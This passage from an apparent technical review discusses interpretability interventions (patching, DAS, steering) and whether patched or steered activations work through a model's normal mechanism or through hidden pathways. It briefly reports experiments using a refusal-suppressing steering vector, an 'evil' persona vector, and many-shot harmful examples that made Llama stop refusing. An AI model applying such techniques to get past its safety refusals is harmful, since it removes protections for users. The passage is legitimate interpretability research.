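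The comparison with a neighbouring token position is more convincing. The interventions moved activations about equally far from normal at both positions but had very different effects on stated confidence, so the effect probably didn't come from generally disrupting the model. It could still have come from an unusual pathway that only the first position feeds.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

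Divergence matters only if the later computation responds to it. The simplest case in which it doesn't is a difference v that the next weight matrix W turns into zero:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Grant and colleagues extend this to everything that follows the patched layer. Let ψ be that computation and X a set of activations. The behavioural null-space is the set of all v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

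They call divergence within this space harmless to claims about ψ as a whole. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of some coordinate, and that in natural runs its magnitude grows with the running total. Copying this coordinate from a run with a small total into a run with a large one creates a pair of values that never occur together naturally, but the output stays the same if the sign does. The coordinate's two values then realise the same macro-level state.

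Whether an activation's divergence from natural ones is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A divergent vector can leave the final output unchanged and still alter what an intermediate layer computes. Claims about the normal mechanism are usually about intermediate layers, so an unchanged output is not enough to show that the divergence is harmless for those claims.

Divergence is pernicious, in their terms, when it activates a hidden pathway or makes the model behave differently in some other context. Their shortest example is a layer that decides by the sign of

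y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

In natural runs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. Let the destination be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The patched output equals the source output exactly, even though the patch didn't change h₃ or h₄, which normally determine the decision. A researcher who relied on this match might wrongly report that h₂ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation like that between h₁ and h₂ is unlikely in practice.

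They also show how a steering vector can activate a hidden pathway. The circuit has three ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and the circuit answers A when the score is above zero. Each class has two natural states. The steering vector v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) is the mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states.

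| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, natural: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, natural: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, natural: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, natural: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same steering vector changes the answer from B to A on both inputs. With (0, 0, 1, 1), it works through unit 1, which also produces the answer A in some natural runs. With (0, 0, 1, 0), it instead works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Nobody could detect this difference from the answers, or even from the scores of 0.5 and 0.25, which natural A states also produce.

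Grant and colleagues then move the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The answer A disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. The last row of the table gives reason for some caution about this check. The nearest point is the average of the two A states, and the circuit does not classify that average as A. Both steered activations share this nearest point, so the check would also eliminate the success that depended on unit 1. A point between natural activations is not necessarily natural itself, and later layers may process it quite differently.

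A small extension of the circuit shows how an intervention can look safe in one context and fail in another. The extension adds a third answer, C, and a number from the context. In natural runs, the circuit never outputs C when that number is below 1, but once steering activates unit 3, it outputs C whenever the number exceeds 0.75. Someone who tested the steering vector only with low numbers would see the expected answer every time. Since nobody can try every context, Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and repeat their interventions in varied contexts.

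### Training interventions to stay close

An intervention that never leaves the natural distribution would avoid the problem. Grant and colleagues try to get closer to this by changing how they train DAS. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the values the swap should create. In the adding network, if S should become 9 while z stays at 3, suitable activations come from runs on (4, 5, 3) or (7, 2, 3). The average of these is the counterfactual latent vector, h_CL. The training loss then includes a penalty for ending up far from it:

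total loss = loss of DAS + ε × ½(‖h* − h_CL‖² − cos(h*, h_CL))

Here h* is the patched activation, cos is the cosine similarity, and ε sets the weight of the penalty.

They first added the penalty to an existing Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. With small values of ε, the patched activations moved closer to natural ones, and interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. So at least part of the original divergence wasn't needed to control the answers.

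They then built an artificial task with ten classes arranged in a grid along two features, plus 16 dimensions of noise. This time they trained the rotation either on the usual behavioural loss or on a version of the penalty restricted to the two features. Accuracy was nearly perfect either way (0.997 and 0.999), but the earth mover's distance along the features was 0.032 with the behavioural loss and 0.007 with the penalty. When they trained the rotation on one group of classes and applied it to another, the penalty gave better results. Across 30 training runs, the divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

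The last result is the most useful for studying normal causes because it links divergence to a failure that the original accuracy score doesn't reveal. But it comes from a small artificial network, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has limits. The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The penalty also depends on the researcher's hypothesis, which determines which natural activations count as having the right values. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the average of several natural activations may not behave like any of them, as in the circuit with three units.

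One could instead learn what natural activations look like without any hypothesis about variables. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a diffusion model on a language model's activations, then used it to keep steered activations close to natural ones.

### Whether any prompt could produce a steered activation

Patching at least begins with natural activations. A steered activation may have no natural counterpart at all, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could produce it. A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, and each prompt gives one activation per token position at a given layer. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore separate points in a continuous space, with gaps between them. They prove that steering almost surely lands in a gap:

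- A randomly drawn steering vector almost surely does not turn an activation from one prompt into a natural activation from another.
- The same holds for a vector computed as a difference of means, as long as each of the two sets contains at least two prompts and the prompts vary in length and wording.
- If someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token position, the activations almost surely differ again at the next position.

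"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights with which training begins. The proofs all have the same structure. Let Θ be the weights, r the activation before steering, v the steering vector and r′ the natural activation it would have to match, and define

g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

A match requires g to be exactly zero. For the usual smooth kinds of transformer, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. One setting of the weights for which g is positive is therefore enough to show that a match has probability zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for each case. They use earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend the result from initial weights to trained ones. The theorems apply to exact arithmetic, without rounding.

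The result about the next position shows that adding a vector has the same problem as patching when the model generates further tokens. A vector tailored to reproduce one activation from another prompt does not make the rest of the run follow that prompt.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B). They tested one vector that suppresses refusal and another that produces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt from its activations one position at a time, trying tokens from the vocabulary until one gives the right activation. It recovered every prompt from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they instead chose the token with the closest activation at each position,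 they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it does without steering.

This search considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tested longer ones. They put up to 64 harmful questions, each with the steered model's answer, before the test question. With 32 or 64 of these examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples, and the distance grew with the number of examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and steering suppress refusal by different means.

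That conclusion may be right, but the distances are weak evidence for it. A long series of examples changes an activation in many ways that have nothing to do with refusal, such as recording the format of the examples, and the measure counts all of these. Two activations could be far apart overall and still agree in the few directions that decide whether the model refuses. To find out, one would have to compare them in those directions, or swap just that part between the two runs. (For *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), researchers made a closer comparison and found that popular steering methods do not shift activations token by token as prompts do.)

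### Whether an exact match is too much to ask

The theorems are correct, but a critic could say that their standard should not matter to anyone. Because the reachable activations are separate points, almost any change misses them. Adding a billionth to one neuron's value would move an activation off the set, but nobody thinks that this changes the mechanism. Many partial patches would also fail, including some that match a natural activation to the sixth decimal place. The search for matching prompts did not require exact matches either, because processing prompts in batches introduces small numerical differences. Mishra and colleagues instead accepted a token as a match when its distance was about ten times smaller than the next best token's.

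On the macro-level view of causes, the activations don't have to be exactly equal, as long as the differences don't affect later layers. The theorems can't establish whether this condition holds, because they don't distinguish a tiny difference in an irrelevant direction from a huge one in a direction that matters. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

Reachability is also too weak a standard in one respect, because the possible prompts include every string of random tokens that fits in the context window. A steered activation could closely match the activation from one of these strings and still be unlike any that occurs when people use the model. To support a claim about natural runs, researchers should compare the steered activation with activations from ordinary inputs.

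The experiments are more informative than the theorems here because they measured distances. For every token in the vocabulary, the steered activations' distance remained large compared with the near-zero distances for natural activations, and increasing the coefficient did not bring the steered activations close to any other token. This shows that typical steering vectors make substantial changes in directions that changing a token does not reproduce, but not that these changes activate a hidden pathway.

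The fact that a vector makes a model comply with a harmful request doesn't show whether any prompt would have the same effect, even if we accept every objection to exact matching.

### Steering along a curve of natural activations

If natural activations lie along a curve, shifting one in a straight line will usually move it off the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering in a straight line with steering along the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point for each day, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven points. The days lie in order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday.

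The model's outputs form a loop too. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and most of the remainder to Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to these probabilities. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

where √p means taking the square root of each probability. They did the same for questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

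Before any intervention, answers that lay far apart among the activations also tended to lie far apart among the outputs. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances correlated less well, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, replacing it at each step with the next point on the path. Following the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes likelier than any day. To compare the paths, they added up how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs, so a lower score is more natural:

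| Task | Correlation of distances, along the curve | Correlation of distances, straight line | Straying of outputs, along the curve | Straying of outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

A perfect circle shows why the straight path does badly. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22r from the centre. No question produces an activation there, and the point doesn't clearly belong to any day. Similarly, the average of the two A states in the three-unit circuit lay between two natural activations but did not behave like either.

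The curve's advantage may depend on details of the experiment. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) used the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The curve and the straight line were almost equally natural for weekdays, with scores of 0.1011 and 0.1014, and the straight line did slightly better for months and ages. Both paths often failed to produce the target answer. At the end of the path, the target day was the model's top answer for only 29% of pairs.

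Oozeer and colleagues blame the way both methods insert the activation. The paths lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, and both methods replace only that part of the activation, leaving the other 4,032 dimensions with their values from the original question. With this partial patch, the model receives a mixture of one question's activation and another's average even at the end of the path. When Oozeer and colleagues replaced the whole activation, using a path that a separate network had learned, the target day ranked first for 76% of pairs and the score for weekdays fell to 0.0085. But this path also came from a different method, so the full replacement may not be the only cause of the improvement. On letters and ages, the learned path produced less natural outputs than the curve and the straight line did.

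They suspect that the two simpler methods score well on those tasks partly because those methods barely steer the model. An intervention that has no effect leaves the output perfectly natural, so a naturalness score is hard to interpret without knowing how far the intervention moved the answer.

### What natural-looking output shows about mechanism

The jumps on the straight path are good evidence that something is wrong with the activations along it, because the model's answers to ordinary questions never spread probability in that way. Smooth output along the curve is weaker evidence that the mechanism is normal. The layers after the intervention compute a continuous function, so activations very close to natural ones must give outputs close to natural ones, but unnatural activations can also give natural outputs. In the circuit with three units, an unnatural activation produced a natural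 score of 0.5 through a unit that natural runs never use.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the reverse direction by searching for activations that would produce a path along the curve of natural outputs. The activations they found followed the activation curve much better than a straight line did, with an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months. The fit for ages was only 0.47. This counts against the idea that natural outputs could just as easily come from activations anywhere in the space. However, they searched only 32 dimensions, chosen because natural activations vary strongly along them, so the search could not have found any hidden pathway that depends on a direction in which natural activations hardly vary.

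The place of the intervention also limits what the results can show. Layer 28 is close to the end of the 32-layer network, so the model may already have computed the answer, Friday, by then. If so, moving the activation to the point for Saturday mostly overwrites that answer and doesn't test how the model adds four days to Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues list as a limitation that they controlled outputs directly and have yet to try the method on intermediate variables. The smooth sequence of days also doesn't occur in a natural run, where the activation at layer 28 takes one value and doesn't pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on its way from Monday to Thursday.

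They also suggest that curves fitted to natural activations could help with the non-linear representation dilemma, by ruling out the contrived maps that can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. Staying close to natural activations would not be enough to rule out these maps, because a contrived map could always return an activation right next to a natural one that leads to the desired answer. If the approach works, it will be because a smooth curve with one or two coordinates has far less freedom than an arbitrary map. Researchers would have to show that the same curve supports correct predictions on inputs they did not use to fit it.

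When an intervention succeeds, closeness to natural activations is also not a reliable sign that it worked through the normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and found that two common measures of distance from natural activations could not reliably identify which successful interventions depended on those pathways.

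## The right answer through a pathway the model does not normally use

Researchers knew that a patch could succeed through a hidden pathway before anyone had measured how far patched activations differ from natural ones. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built an example small enough to check by hand, then looked for the same effect in two language models.

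### Three hidden units

The network receives a number x and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₃ copies the input and passes it on. The unit h₁ also copies the input, but the output gives it no weight, so it is disconnected. The unit h₂ is 0 for every input, although the output would respond strongly to any change in it. Makelov and colleagues call such a unit dormant.

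Suppose a researcher wants the network to treat an input of 1 as if it were 3. The destination run has h = (1, 0, 1) and the source run has h = (3, 0, 3). If she copies h₃ alone, the activation becomes (1, 0, 3) and the output is 3, as expected. Now suppose she patches along the direction

v = (1, 1, 0)/√2

To patch along a direction of length 1, she replaces the activation's component in that direction and leaves the rest alone:

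h patched = h destination + (v · h source − v · h destination) v

The two components are 3/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 v, which is (1, 1, 0). The activation becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The same patch gives the expected answer for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%. But h₃, the unit that normally carries the number, keeps its old value of 1. The whole change in the output comes from h₂, which is 0 in every natural run.

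Copying h₁ alone has no effect because the output ignores it, and copying h₂ alone has no effect because its value is 0 in both runs. Patching along v takes half of the difference in h₁ between the two runs and adds it to h₂, which changes the output. If v made some other angle θ with h₁, the share added would be cos θ sin θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the most effective mixture of the two units would end at this v.

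### The same effect in GPT-2

The first language model Makelov and colleagues tested was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes almost nothing to this task.

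Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the name's position in two places, the hidden activations of that MLP block and the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects and sentence templates that had not occurred in training. Their main measure was the share of the logit difference that a patch removes,

1 − LD patched / LD original

A value of 0% means the patch has no effect. Above 100%, the model usually prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the patch. They also split each direction into a part that later weights read and a part that has no effect on those weights' output. The MLP block's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Later components together read every part of the residual stream, so for directions there, they counted only what three of the name-copying heads read.

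| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP block removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP activation, which contains this direction, makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. Removing the part of the direction that the weights ignore also eliminates most of the effect, although that part cannot affect the output by itself. The ignored part plays the role of h₁, and the rest of the direction plays the role of h₂. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.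 Makelov and colleagues also confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it in runs without patching, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

A further experiment suggests that the direction in the MLP block depends little on what the block has learned. Makelov and colleagues created an MLP block with random weights and trained a DAS direction in it. They then patched along that direction and added the resulting change to the real block's output. The effect was even stronger than with the trained weights.

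They expect such directions wherever an MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's output matrix can write any vector into the residual stream, including the one that carries the signal, so a dormant direction exists. The hidden layer is also four times as wide as the residual stream and preserves most of the information it receives, so some ignored direction is likely to vary with the signal.

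The second model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. For each pair of facts, they trained a direction to change the answer, for instance from Paris to Rome after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The patches worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation. They also proved that for every such patch, a small permanent edit to the output matrix has the same effect at that token. Researchers use similar edits to change what a model recalls, and Peter Hase and colleagues had found in 2023 that these edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Hidden pathways could explain this, in which case a successful edit in a layer would be poor evidence that the model stores the fact there.

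In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) recommend patching the residual stream, because every signal between layers has to pass through it. They also recommend checking more than the final answer.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how a network represents information, which a good method should be able to discover. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

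They first argue that the check on the ignored part would also classify h₃ as an illusion. The output weights in the small network are (0, 2, 1), so the part of h₃ that affects the output is its projection on that vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They replace v in the patching formula with this shorter vector. For the inputs 1 and 3, the output then rises only to 1.4, so h₃ loses 80% of its effect and fails the check.

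However, the formula replaces a component correctly only when the vector has length 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 3 again and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The check still can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the illusory direction also passes. The network has only one output, so the part of any direction that the weights read points along (0, 2, 1). The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the weights read 768 dimensions.

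Their other argument about the small network is harder to answer. One can describe the network as computing x − x + x, where the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. On this description, the illusory direction carries the input in every natural run, but the second direction always cancels its contribution. The patch changes the illusory direction and leaves the second one as it was. Makelov and colleagues had themselves shown that rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction take over the role of h₃. They reply that in GPT-2, a similar redescription would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with the residual stream, although different components seem to do different jobs. They also find it implausible that strong effects cancel almost exactly in every MLP block between two communicating components.

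The choice of word matters little for a claim about normal causes, because on either description the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to which name the model chooses in natural runs. A researcher who inferred from the DAS patch that the model normally gets the name's position from this block would be wrong.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from language models weak. The patch in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that the share of the logit difference removed can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the patch removes about half of the logit difference without changing anything important. But the model in this example was almost undecided before the patch, whereas GPT-2 prefers the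 right name by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads normally contribute to the answer, so we should not expect patching a single component to change many answers.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, and many directions could do that. It would probably fail on any other pair, so researchers who tested it on new examples, as is usual, would not have mistaken it for the model's way of recalling facts.

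Both sides expect the effect to be common in MLP blocks. Wu and colleagues expect this because there is no reason for natural activations to stay constant in directions that later weights map to zero.

### Planting pathways whose effect is known

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody knew the true mechanism in GPT-2. Liu and Chen avoided this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to language models, so that they could switch the pathways off and see which interventions depended on them. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

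The models performed two tasks. In the agreement task, the model should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". In the gender task, it should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" and not "she". Each intervention changed the residual stream at one token position and succeeded if the model then preferred the source prompt's answer.

A planted pathway begins with a unit in a layer after the patched one. The unit computes

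a = ReLU(u · x − b)

Here x is the rescaled input to that layer's MLP block at the last token, and u is a direction that Liu and Chen chose. They set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all of these prompts and does not change the model's behaviour on them. If an intervention pushes u · x above b, the unit switches on and affects the output.

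They planted 24 units at a time. Natural activations vary a lot along half of the directions u, so an intervention can cross the threshold by overshooting. They hardly vary along the other half, as with the dormant unit in the small network. The pathways came in four kinds:

- *Silent* pathways are new units that push directly towards one of the answers or towards a random token.
- *Hijacking* pathways drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
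- *Distributed* pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

Silent, hijacking and distributed pathways are visible in the sense that they push individual units outside their natural range. In-range pathways don't.

To find out whether an intervention depended on the pathways, Liu and Chen ran it once with them and once without. Let LD be the logit difference in favour of the answer the model gives with the pathways on, and LD off the same difference with them off. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin:

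LD − LD off > LD/2

An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the expected answer but the answer flips when the planted pathways are turned off, making LD off negative. Suppose LD is 4. If LD off is 1, the intervention is pathway-dominated, but the model would have given the same answer without those pathways. If LD off is −2, the model gave the expected answer only because of them.

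They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, each with its own combination of settings such as the model, task, patched location and kind of pathway. The interventions included full patches, mean-difference steering with coefficients up to 5, and several versions of DAS.

### Why distance is a poor guide

If hidden pathways respond to unnatural activations, measuring how far each patched activation lies from natural ones might identify the wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen evaluated such measures by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

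They tested the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ones, which Grant and colleagues had used. On the gender task, both had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. So interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

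Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger change. This happens in the three-unit network, where natural activations have the form (x, 0, x). The illusory patch produced (2, 1, 1), which lies 1.22 from the nearest such point, and the patch of h₃ produced (1, 0, 3), which lies 1.41 away.

Some of the reversal probably comes from the benchmark's design. The thresholds were less than one standard deviation above the natural maximum, so a small overshoot could activate the pathways. The interventions also included steering at high strengths, which moves even genuine successes far from natural activations. Distance might work better for pathways that are harder to reach. It was also more informative when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and tried to detect the pathway-dominated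 ones; distance to the nearest natural activation then had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84. But a researcher interpreting a successful patch has already excluded the failures.

They also tested a check that Grant and colleagues proposed. The check isolates the unnatural part of the patched activation, adds it to activations from natural runs, and measures how much the answer changes. Its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, so it was better than chance in some configurations and worse than chance in others.

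### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLP blocks, they record its range at the last token across natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every one of these neurons to its range, and calculate the hidden-pathway contribution,

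HPC = max(0, LD − LD clamped) / M

where M is the median size of the logit difference in natural runs. For example, if clamping lowers LD from 5 to −1 and M is 4, HPC is 1.5, which means that unusual activity supplied one and a half times the usual margin. If the patch differs from natural activations only in directions that later layers ignore, clamping changes nothing and HPC is 0. The test does not require knowing where a pathway is, or whether one exists.

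In a second version, they first project each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural activations, then clamp it. This can remove unusual combinations of values even when each value is within its range. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models, among successful interventions only.

| Measure | Gender, visible pathways | Agreement, visible pathways | Gender, in-range pathways | Agreement, in-range pathways |
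|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways are weaker evidence than they appear, because a silent unit is always 0 in natural runs. Clamping it to its natural range therefore switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. For this reason, Liu and Chen treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test. On the in-range pathways, clamping alone did little better than chance in most cases. Projecting first helped with both Pythia models and with Qwen on the agreement task, but not with Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57) on the gender task.

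The numbers are also somewhat unstable, so the second decimal place means little. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from different GPT-2 configurations on the gender task instead of averaging the scores, the AUROC of clamping on visible pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. When they repeated one configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes dropped from 246 to 66 and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. Clamping still outperformed distance in both cases.

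### DAS in a model with hidden pathways

Full patches and steering vectors activate a hidden pathway only by accident, whereas DAS training rewards any direction that gives the expected answers.

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% for GPT-2, 17% to 26% for the smaller Pythia model, about 46% for the larger one, and 47% to 76% for Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal for agreement, which leaves DAS little to gain from a planted pathway. With in-range pathways, the share on the gender task was lower, at 6% to 25%.

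Training DAS on the original model does not fully protect against this problem. Liu and Chen took directions from unmodified models and applied them to models with planted pathways at up to four times the normal strength. In models with visible pathways, 31% to 77% of the successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated.

They also made DAS search in the wrong place by excluding the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most and the direction DAS had found in the original model. On the gender task with visible pathways, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and at least 76% of these successes were pathway-dominated.

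All of these interventions changed the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because no earlier component can send a signal past the patch at that position. But this doesn't protect against a hidden pathway that begins after the patch, as all the planted ones do. Liu and Chen conclude that when such a pathway is easier to use than the normal mechanism, high interchange intervention accuracy is no evidence about that mechanism. They planted the pathways to be easy to use, so the percentages describe what DAS does in such a model, and we can't infer from them how many ordinary models are like it.

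Liu and Chen made DAS rely less on the planted pathways in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to its training objective. Grant and colleagues had penalised patched activations for lying far from natural ones. Liu and Chen applied a similar penalty to the activations of later MLP blocks, measuring their distance from natural runs that give the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, the success rate of DAS fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the pathway-dominated share of its successes fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. So a direction that works mostly without the planted pathways existed, but ordinary DAS training had selected another because its success rate was slightly higher.

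The penalty did not fix restricted DAS. It lowered the success rate (from 66% to 17% for hijacking pathways), but at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. The experiment also cannot show whether the penalty removes in-range pathways from unrestricted DAS on this task, because none of unrestricted DAS's successes depended on them even without the penalty. Liu and Chen have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

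### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen repeated the clamping test on the four models as released to see whether interventions in ordinary models show the same signs. They counted a success as suspect if HPC was above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. They also tested three of the models on completing a sentence with the right name.

At most 0.8% of successes were suspect for any model and task when the intervention was a full patch, mean-difference steering, ordinary DAS, or DAS mixed with random directions. Qwen's results on the gender task come from only 1,053 successes, because interventions at the subject of the sentence rarely changed the model's answer.

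Results from restricted DAS were more mixed. In the larger Pythia model, Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest natural variation and the one that ordinary DAS had found. Restricted DAS then succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. The simplest explanation is that the model's normal signal is spread over many directions, so enough of it remains for the patch to work after two are excluded. We therefore can't assume that a patch outside the main directions uses a hidden pathway.

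In Qwen, the same procedure on the agreement task produced 154 successes, of which 49 (32%) were suspect. When Liu and Chen excluded the four directions of greatest variation, 47 of 155 (30%) were suspect. On the gender task, 10 of 71 successes were suspect without this exclusion and 8 of 69 with it. All the suspect successes occurred at the last token in layer 20 of 28. No full patch or mean-difference patch was suspect there, and only 2 of 808 successes of ordinary DAS were. The neurons involved are active in natural runs, but the patch drove them outside their usual range. The patched activations were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural ones as those produced by full patches at the same place.

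These are the best candidates so far for hidden pathways that nobody planted, but Liu and Chen don't claim to have confirmed any. Clamping can exaggerate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself. Restricted DAS also succeeded on only 6% of examples in the agreement task, so the suspect cases make up about 2% of all attempts, and few researchers would use this method to locate a variable.

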